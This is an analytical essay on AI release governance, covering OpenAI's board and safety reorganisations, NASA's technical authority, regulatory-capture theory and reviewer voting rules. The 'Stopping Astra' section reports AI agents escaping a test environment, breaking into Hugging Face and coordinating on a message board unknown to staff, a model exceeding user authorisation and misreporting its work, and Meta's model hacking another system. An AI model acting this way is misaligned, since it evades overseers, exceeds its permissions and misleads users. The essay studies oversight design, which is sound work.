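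Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely telling others that none was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and based his answers on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. His testimony is therefore an opinion about how boards should behave and not evidence of what Altman did. thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thinks skipping the review was "not crazy" and that the serious offence was misreporting the lawyers' advice.

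In each of these disputes, a product allegedly moved forward without an approval, or without one that the directors thought it had. This is reason to doubt that the board was a dependable veto, but it doesn't show capture, because nobody has published a full record of which models the board considered, how many it delayed, and what it asked the companies to change. Kokotajlo said that safety procedures such as the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean that the board had little power or that staff had fixed the problems before the review.

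### A board fires its chief executive

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and voted to dismiss Altman, who they said had not been consistently candid with them. Toner, one of the four, later said they had all concluded they couldn't believe what he told them, according to Fortune (2024). Tasha McCauley, another of the four, testified at the trial that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed.

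The dismissal lasted only days. At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained their decision or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal. The board then reversed its decision, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

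The directors had the formal authority to remove Altman but couldn't run the company without the staff. Employees are free to quit, so the ultimatum wasn't force, but unlike a vote or an argument, an ultimatum with a 30-minute deadline is a threat. Murati seems to have had a practical motive. She had complained about Altman herself but feared the company would collapse without him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

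The directors may have lost because of how they used their power. They refused to explain their reasons, partly to protect Murati as a source, and by thezvi's account they didn't explain them even to her. They might have held out longer with a written finding to show employees. The crisis is also a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI's current safety committee halted a release. The committee would still need the staff to carry out its order, but they would have much less reason to revolt over a month's delay than over the loss of their chief executive.

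### Safety teams under a research executive

OpenAI reorganised its safety work in July 2026, as Johannes Heidecke, who had led its safety systems for two years, was leaving. In a memo to staff, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job in the interim. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* gives the arguments for and against the change.

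Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A team that sees a model only just before launch can approve it or cause an expensive delay. If the team joins during training, it can ask for changes when they are easier to make. It also learns more about how the model works. Similar familiarity with the product was the best argument for letting Boeing's engineers certify Boeing's aircraft.

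Critics answered that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to block a product. The person who sets its budget and judges its leaders is also responsible for research progress. If Jain objects to a model that Glaese wants to ship, Jain has to disagree with the boss, and some objections may never go beyond the two of them. Objections can also be raised through OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive appoints its members.

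In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added the denial and admitted that it should have asked the company first. A spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, so the dispute was largely about whether a team still exists when its subjects have separate leaders within existing teams.

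It matters more whether anyone still compares the risks with one another. Suppose the cyber lead and the biology lead each think a model is barely acceptable. Each might approve it alone, while a person responsible for both risks might reject it because it passed only narrowly on both. Jain could do this job, given the time. But a central team can let warnings pile up unread, and specialists who work beside the engineers may get quicker results.

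The Preparedness team had never been very stable. Aleksander Mądry, its head, moved to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare project. The newsletter Obsolete quoted OpenAI as saying it had spread preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to run Preparedness in February 2026 and held the job for about five months. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026. Her one-year term as chair should have ended before then, so her departure didn't necessarily leave the group without a leader.

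Ordinary management can explain much of this turnover. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI by August, including people who ran sales and operations, as the company prepared to go public. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, an unnamed source said colleagues saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. To show that safety staff fared worse than others, someone would have to compare their departure rate with that of another team, such as sales, over the same months.

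OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on the long-term risks of advanced AI, two in 2024 and one in February 2026. Rosie Campbell, who worked in one of them, testified in the Musk trial that she saw no suitable role left for her after her team closed, and that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without that work. The teams did research and gave advice, and there is no sign that any could block a release. Closing them removed people who might have raised objections but did not change the formal approval process.

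Judging by the few decisions OpenAI has announced, its safety staff seem to have become less willing to accept the same bad test results since the July changes. They should have become more willing if a faction had used those changes to take control of the release decision.

### Stopping Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The safety staff couldn't veto activity they didn't know about, and there is no sign that anyone hid it from them. Over the next two months, OpenAI made several decisions about these events and about Astra, a separate model it was preparing for release.

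| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Pauses research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; stops some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announces that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity; pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| August 18 | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
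| August 28 | Restarts a large training run it had paused |
| September 1 | Rates Astra Critical, and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| Late September | Withholds a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra |

These company statements are more specific than most. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before. Forlini calls the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety. The pause was more than symbolic, because the extra monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. But OpenAI kept selling its products, so it lost time and computing power rather than current customers.

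The Preparedness Framework requires a halt for Critical models, but that rule only partly explains OpenAI's decisions to pause and restart. The two-week pause came after the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The restart may not have broken the rule, since the company said that new security requirements were in place by then. But OpenAI wrote those requirements, judged that it had met them and chose when to resume.

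OpenAI hasn't said who made these decisions. Its announcements would have been the same whether Altman reluctantly accepted the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to pause or the group agreed with him after he had already decided to stop. The advisers would have had real influence in the first case, but may have had none in the second.

The closest thing to a working veto belongs to teams further down the organisation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and tests. If a monitor finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

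This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the opposite of what happened the night before the Challenger launch. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover what happens if the research team calls an alarm false and the safety team disagrees, or who may restart a paused run. OpenAI also didn't report how often staff had paused a run or how often a manager had overruled them, which would be much better evidence than the rule itself.

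GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model that wasn't released. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and didn't describe its own work to them well enough. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but Jain described a trade-off, because a model that persists when a task gets difficult is more likely to overstep.

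An approval process that had become a formality would have let this model through. But Jain's statement doesn't show whether anyone senior wanted to release it. Customers dislike software that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did, so the head of product could have opposed the release for commercial reasons. OpenAI was also under political pressure, with executives from several AI companies due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

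A decision tests reviewers' veto only when they want to stop and the leaders want to go ahead. Suppose OpenAI makes five release decisions a year, the safety staff object to one of them, and the leaders already agree with half of those objections. A real test would then come about once every two years. The withheld model shows that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes stop a release, which is valuable, but the safety staff may still be unable to stop one that the leaders want.

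In 2024, three people told a reporter that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush new tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. According to the article, carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The sources were anonymous because they feared retaliation, so outsiders can't tell how senior they were or whether they had seen the final results. If they were right, the leaders set the date first and left the reviewers to fit the tests around it, which put pressure on the testing rather than on anyone's vote.

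In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had earlier released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a report that called it a frontier model. OpenAI may still have run safety tests on GPT-4.1, but the company that wanted to launch the model also decided whether to label it a frontier model, and that label can determine whether a safety report is published.

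### Dismissals and a resignation

A reviewer who expects to lose her job for objecting may keep quiet, so dismissals can weaken a safety review even if its rules stay the same. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called absolutely false.

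Her objection came before the dismissal, but the timing alone doesn't show why she was dismissed. Investigators would want to know whether OpenAI had treated similar complaints against other managers the same way, and whether other opponents of the plan kept their jobs. Even if the company's account is true, colleagues who didn't know the details may have concluded that objecting was risky.

Later in the year, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint. Any company that holds valuable secrets has to enforce such rules, but it can also use them to punish someone for warning outsiders about a danger. The reports don't identify the information or its recipients, so the dismissals are as consistent with ordinary management as with retaliation.

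David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, chose to resign in early October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture broken. NDTV Profit reports that he had worked there for about three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 major launches. He is therefore a named witness with first-hand knowledge of both the rules and the evidence behind the releases.

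Robinson didn't think another rule would fix the problem. He criticised OpenAI for releasing a system, finding its faults and then strengthening the safeguards, because he thought this guaranteed some failures, which would get worse as models improved. He thought the company was moving from launch to launch, too confident that it could solve problems as they arose. He wanted AI companies to use safety expertise from other fields, and to develop a better science of how models behave unobserved before building much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

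Both could be right, because a company can block the models that fail its tests and still have tests that are too easy. Robinson's criticism resembles Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept O-ring damage. If something similar happened at OpenAI, no faction captured the release decision, and giving the safety staff a stronger veto would achieve little while they shared the company's optimism.

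The published extracts from his essay also don't identify a release that went ahead over the reviewers' objections, so they are stronger evidence about the atmosphere in which people made decisions than about any one decision. His judgement that the process wasn't careful enough deserves more weight than an outsider's, because he had helped to write the rules and spent years explaining the results to the public. Some readers will still think that he simply wanted less risk than his employer did.

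### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic faced a similar decision that summer and chose differently. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Yet in August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its training pause days later.

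OpenAI might have paused because its safety staff had more influence, or because its safeguards needed more repair than Anthropic's. Anthropic might have continued because it was better prepared, or because nobody there could make it stop. An outside team would have to test both companies' safeguards in the same way to distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic also held back in June 2026, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, described the release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). As with the withheld OpenAI model, the account of restraint comes from the company itself, and it is unclear from that account whether a reviewer had insisted on it.

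Four months earlier, Mrinank Sharma had resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research. In his farewell letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. His unease is relevant, but without an example it doesn't show that Anthropic overruled anyone.

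The best-documented complaint about Google DeepMind concerns publication. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people then considered the most capable model available, without a safety report. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that this broke promises the company had made to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Google may have tested the model thoroughly and approved it by the normal procedure, but by publishing late, it kept outsiders from checking the results when an objection could have made a difference.

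Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model it was developing had hacked into another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access. Independence gives a tester less reason to please the developer, but doesn't make the tester competent. The disclosure doesn't identify who at Meta had approved the test or could have called it off.

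The evidence on xAI is thinner still. Musk, its founder, testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them, according to TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. He may have known the documents by another name, and a chief executive can delegate reading them. But if he doesn't read them, whoever summarises the tests for him has much influence over what xAI releases. Campbell testified that xAI's approach to safety was probably inferior to OpenAI's, according to Sarkariforms. Musk's own lawyers had called her, so she had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI, but she was judging xAI from the outside.

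## Designs that make a veto harder to capture, and what they cost

No rules can make capture impossible. Some force a faction to win over more people or wait longer, but they usually make reviews slower, more expensive or harder to correct when the reviewers are wrong.

### Appointing and removing reviewers

In the hypothetical release committee, the chief executive appoints all five members. If the chief executive picked only two, the board two and an outside scientific academy one, no appointer would control three votes. This works only if the appointers want different things, because a board that always followed the chief executive would in effect give the chief executive four seats.

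Staggered terms slow a takeover. If a body has five seats with five-year terms, and one term ends each year, someone who controls every appointment but starts with no allies needs three years to get a majority. If all the terms end together, that person can fill a majority of the seats in a day. But the delay also protects a faction that already holds all five seats, because reformers would need the same three years to outvote it.

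Neither arrangement helps much if the appointer can dismiss members at will, as the recent removals from American commissions showed. A company can promise its reviewers more security, because *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's executive power, not private employers. Its charter could allow removal only for a stated cause, such as neglect or misconduct, and have someone other than the chief executive decide whether that cause exists. This would also make a lazy or captured reviewer hard to remove.

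Some of the best evidence on job security comes from central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence had lower inflation. In developing countries the laws made no clear difference, but inflation was higher where the bank's governor changed more often. Legal protection seems to help mainly where governments respect it. Even that is uncertain, because countries whose voters dislike inflation may also be more likely to protect their central banks.

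Splitting appointments also gives more people the chance to leave a seat empty. Members could stay on until a successor arrives, but then an appointer who likes the current member can extend the term by doing nothing. Alternatively, a reserve appointer could fill any seat left empty for 60 days, so an appointer who stalled would lose the choice.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

People find it easier to agree on a fair quorum and default outcome before they know which model the rules will apply to. Publishing the rules also makes later changes visible, although it doesn't prevent them.

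A deadline alone doesn't stop stalling, because whichever side prefers the default outcome can still wait for the deadline to pass. The rules could instead send an overdue case to a different body, such as the board, and keep the release on hold until it decides. Neither side could then win by delay alone, though a developer who expects the board to be friendlier might submit evidence late so that the case goes there. Starting the review period only once the evidence is complete would help, but someone has to decide when it is complete.

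Written reasons made the FDA's refusal of Plan B easier to challenge, because reviewers could compare Galson's argument about adolescents with the agency's treatment of other drugs. A faction with good lawyers can still write convincing reasons, but this is harder if the committee must state before testing starts which results would lead it to refuse.

Recording who dissented helps investigators, but it also lets the chief executive reward or punish individual votes, as in Dal Bó's bribery scheme. Members could instead file their votes and reasons with an outside trustee who has no say over their careers and who opens the file after an accident or a fixed number of years. They might still write less frankly if they expected a court to order the file's release.

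Reviewers also need a way to appeal when they are overruled. Thiokol's engineers had nobody else to turn to once their managers had decided to recommend launching Challenger. If any member of the release committee can refer an approval to the board, a faction has to win over all five members or the board as well. Under a NASA policy directive (2023), employees can use a procedure called Formal Dissent to take a serious disagreement to higher levels of management.

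The drawback of allowing appeals is delay. With five releases a year and ten working days for each appeal, a member who appealed every release would add 50 working days of delay a year.

### Inspectors who each know half the story

A regulator who knows everything about a company is well placed to hide information in return for favors. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that splitting the work among several regulators can make capture harder, even if all of them are willing to be captured.

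Suppose a model may have a security flaw, a biological flaw or both. The first flaw anyone reports delays the release and costs the developer $10 million. A second adds only $4 million, because the release is already late. A single inspector who finds just one flaw knows there is no other and can ask for nearly $10 million to keep quiet.

Now suppose one inspector checks security and another checks biology, and the two have no contact. The security inspector finds a flaw but doesn't know whether the biology inspector has found one too. If the biology inspector has found one and reports it, hiding the security flaw is worth only $4 million to the developer, so a security inspector who wants to be certain of a deal can't ask for more than that.

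The public can keep inspectors honest by paying them at least as much for reporting a flaw as they could get for hiding it. Splitting the job reduces the necessary payment from $10 million to $4 million if there is one flaw, and from $14 million to $8 million if there are two.

The main condition for this result, as Laffont and Martimort state, is that inspectors make only offers that the developer will accept no matter what else it is hiding. An inspector who thought there was a 70% chance that the other inspector had found nothing could demand $10 million and get $7 million on average, but would risk being turned down and perhaps reported.

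The inspectors must also not share what they know, but if they never talk, neither can notice that a model has barely passed both reviews. They could each file a signed finding first and compare notes afterwards.

Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, instead split the work between one body that inspects before an accident and another that investigates afterwards. They assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If the cost of hiding a payment rises with the square of its size, one payment of 10 costs 100 to hide, while two payments of 5 cost 50 in total. If one body did both jobs, the firm could split its bribes this way. A separate investigator removes that option and might also expose the first inspector's deal with the firm.

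Canada once had a single transport department that wrote the aviation safety rules, licensed the airlines, ran the airports and investigated the crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy, by contrast, merged an office that supported compliance at its nuclear sites with one that oversaw their safety. Hiriart and colleagues doubt that the merger was wise, but they don't measure what happened to safety after either change, so neither case tests their theory. They also cite a model by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials who each set their own price end up taking too much in bribes. In the same way, each additional reviewer with a veto could hold out for a favour.

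For an AI company, the practical lesson is fairly modest. The people who approved a model shouldn't also investigate its failures.

### Evidence that doesn't come through the developer

Outside testers can give a committee facts that the developer's staff missed or left out. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. Where the assessment requires it and security allows, evaluators should also get records of the model's reasoning and a version of the model with minimal safeguards.

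The code has two gaps. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, so a faction could avoid a review by winning an argument about that label. Developers also choose the evaluators themselves, and a similar arrangement caused a large part of the problem with the Gujarat auditors before the experiment. A regulator or an industry-funded pool could assign evaluators instead. Four weeks of testing may delay a release, although it can partly overlap with the company's own tests, and every outside team with deep access gives thieves another target.

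From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers under SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to do so. A yearly audit will usually come too late to stop a particular release, but auditors could still discover that a committee approved a model before the test results arrived, or that managers labelled a major release as an update. The audit's value will depend heavily on who selects the auditors and whether they can see the original records rather than a summary.

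A release committee doesn't review models that never come up for release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use some of their most advanced systems only internally, partly to automate their own research. They propose that each company create an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise this use, and share key safety information with cleared staff and government agencies. The government would then have some of the facts even if the company's managers dominated both bodies. But more people would know about systems that spies would like to steal.

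### A public-interest group at the table

Close contact helps a regulator and a company solve problems together, but it also makes capture easier. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) discusses a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that enforcement was friendlier where an agency dealt with few companies, covered one industry, sent the same inspectors repeatedly and hired more of them from that industry. The same conditions give each side time to learn whether the other will keep a corrupt bargain. Rotating inspectors makes such bargains harder, but it also prevents useful cooperation.

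Ayres and Braithwaite propose to keep the close relationship and add a third party to watch it. A public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union, would get three powers:

- It could see all the information that the regulator has.
- It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It could sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

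A group's power to sue matters most when a captured regulator does nothing, because the group can act without the regulator's permission. The group can also embarrass or punish officials who fail to enforce the law. In workplace safety, for example, an elected union representative could take part in discussions between the employer and the government inspector.

A faction could also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that other organisations should be able to compete for its seat and that rivals inside the group should be able to replace its leaders. This requires every member to have access to the information, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the representative has been captured. The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the proposal underestimates how many subtle ways interest groups can influence policy.

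Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. The Australian study supports their account of the problem but doesn't test the remedy. The remedy is also harder to apply to AI, because test results may include instructions for building a weapon. A company could show such results to two or three cleared representatives, but not to every member of a large organisation. The other members would then have to trust those representatives, which weakens the competition that is supposed to keep them honest.

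A group that opposes all powerful AI could also use its seat to delay every release. Requiring it to persuade a court before it could block one would limit that risk, but would also make it slower to stop a dangerous release.

### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget also controlled its technical requirements and could waive them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them" (quoted in Spaceflight Now). Under this design, the engineers who judged a waiver would no longer work for the manager who wanted it.

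NASA created the authority within its chief engineer's office. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which assessed NASA's response to the accident, welcomed the authority because people free of the programme's budget and schedule pressures would check waivers. The group judged that NASA had fully met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations that the board wanted carried out before the next flight. But seven of the group's 26 members added an annex that blamed poor leadership for "persistent cultural symptoms", according to *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005). They doubted that NASA's managers had changed as much as its formal structure.

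Michael Griffin changed the arrangement soon after becoming NASA's administrator in 2005. Minutes in SpaceRef's *NASA Strategic Management Council Meeting* (2007) record him telling NASA's field centre directors not to run the missions, and the mission directors not to run the centres. He called this separation of powers the foundation of technical authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe three such authorities, for engineering, safety and health, which NASA delegates to individuals at different levels.

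In an early test in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam from its fuel tank could still break off and damage it. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. The two officials didn't appeal, since the crew could have sheltered in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely on July 17, and NASA (2007) counted the flight as its second successful return-to-flight mission.

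One safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But the objection reached the person making the decision, and he had to overrule it openly. In 1986, NASA's top managers didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The technical authority could control waivers within a programme, but it had no final veto over the administrator.

It worked less well when NASA started buying flights from companies. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station. Five thrusters failed on the way, and helium leaked from seven of its eight manifolds. NASA brought the capsule home empty. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) summarises the root causes found by the investigation: NASA's hands-off contract had limited the agency's knowledge of the capsule's development, Boeing had supervised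 its subcontractors poorly, and the NASA programme had put its providers' success ahead of technical rigour. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, called the failures of decision-making and leadership the "most troubling", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

An independent engineer can't object to a fault that the contract prevents them from seeing. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), NASA's safety advisers say technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The advisers worried that staff losses, changes of leadership and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight. A second group of engineers is expensive,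 and managers can cut its staff without changing its formal independence.

NASA's experience supports separate reporting lines more than it supports any particular organisation chart. It isn't a controlled test, because the agency also changed its leaders, spacecraft and contracts over the same two decades.

### Pay, audits and protection for dissenters

A safety reviewer whose bonus depends on launch dates has a reason to approve launches. Paying her for each problem she finds would create the opposite bias. A fixed salary, set by someone outside the product and research teams, avoids both biases but gives her less reason to work hard. Kodama and Chen note that the EU code requires companies to keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly. This is a sensible goal, but the requirement leaves open who decides their pay.

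California's SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees in the state who assess or manage risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

Other employees in California have narrower protection. An engineer outside the risk team is protected only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken a law. A large developer breaks the law if it violates its own published safety framework, so its engineers can safely report less when the framework's promises are vague.

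In Europe, companies that signed the code have promised not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection. These rules don't give employees the power to stop a release, but they make it safer to report risks to someone who might have that power.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised an anonymous channel for staff who thought the company was breaking the policy. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but those about the officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. A complaint about a release that didn't mention the officer could still go to an officer who had approved that release. Sending a copy of every report to a director would close that gap, although directors would have to read many minor complaints.

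An internal audit team could also do this job. Jonas Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argues that such a team should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It would check whether the company's risk controls work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction and depend on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices, and that senior managers can capture the audit team. Capture is less likely if the board, rather than the chief executive, hires the head of audit and sets the team's budget.

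### How many reviewers should have to agree

Adding reviewers protects against wrongful approval much better than against wrongful refusal. If each of *n* independent reviewers wrongly blocks a safe release 5% of the time and all must agree, the chance that at least one blocks it is

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>.

That is 5% with one reviewer and about 19% with four. The table also assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous releases and that a faction has a 10% chance of controlling any given reviewer. These chances are also assumed to be independent.

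| Reviewers | Safe release wrongly blocked | Dangerous release wrongly approved | Faction can force an approval | Faction can force a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, both must agree | 10% | 4% | 1% | 19% |
| Four, all must agree | 19% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 34% |
| Four, three must agree | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 5% |

Under unanimity, a faction must win over all four reviewers to get an unsafe release approved, but it needs only one to block a safe release. Requiring three votes out of four does better than a single reviewer in every column, but it lets through unsafe releases more often than unanimity does.

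The choice between requiring three votes and requiring all four depends on how bad a wrong approval would be. If one model in ten is dangerous, then for roughly every 400 models reviewed, unanimity wrongly blocks about 60 more safe models than the three-vote rule and stops one more dangerous model. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 60 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help cause a pandemic might easily meet that threshold, but one that sometimes gives bad cooking advice would not.

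The calculation overstates the benefit of large committees because real reviewers are seldom independent. If all four rely on the same report from the testing team, they will all miss the danger when the report omits the dangerous result. If the chance of that omission is 10%, the chance of a wrong approval under unanimity rises from 0.2% to about 10%. Adding ten more reviewers who read the same report would barely change that figure, so the company would do better to pay for a second set of tests.

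A mistaken objection also does less damage if reviewers have options short of a full veto. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators get better compliance when they can choose from a range of sanctions and start with the mild ones. A release reviewer could similarly ask for another week of tests, limit the first release to a few customers, or refuse altogether. She might hesitate to cancel a launch over a doubtful result but willingly delay it by a week. However, managers may come to treat the mild options as the only acceptable ones.

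### When a veto changes who gets the job

One objection to giving safety staff a formal veto is that it makes the post more valuable to anyone who wants to control releases. A chief executive who would accept a stubborn adviser may also prefer someone more agreeable if the job includes a veto.

Suppose the stubborn adviser, who has no veto, would spot 80% of dangerous models and persuade the chief executive to stop 60% of those. She would prevent 48% of dangerous releases. Her agreeable replacement has a veto and can block every dangerous model he spots, but if he spots only 40%, the company is slightly less safe than it would be with her.

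That result depends on the chief executive listening. Advisers are likely to be least persuasive when a release is worth the most money. If the stubborn adviser's success rate fell to 30%, she would prevent only 24% of dangerous releases, and the agreeable veto holder would be the better choice, provided he was still willing to say no. An advisory post can also be captured, because a chief executive who dislikes the advice can replace the adviser.

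A better reply is to change who appoints the reviewer when adding the veto. If independent directors gave the stubborn adviser the veto and a fixed term, she could block all of the 80% she spotted. The directors might also choose badly, or choose someone who wanted to block everything, so they would need to look at how candidates had handled both safe and dangerous cases in earlier jobs. A company that adds a veto but leaves the appointment with the chief executive could at least publish the same information about each new reviewer and their predecessor.
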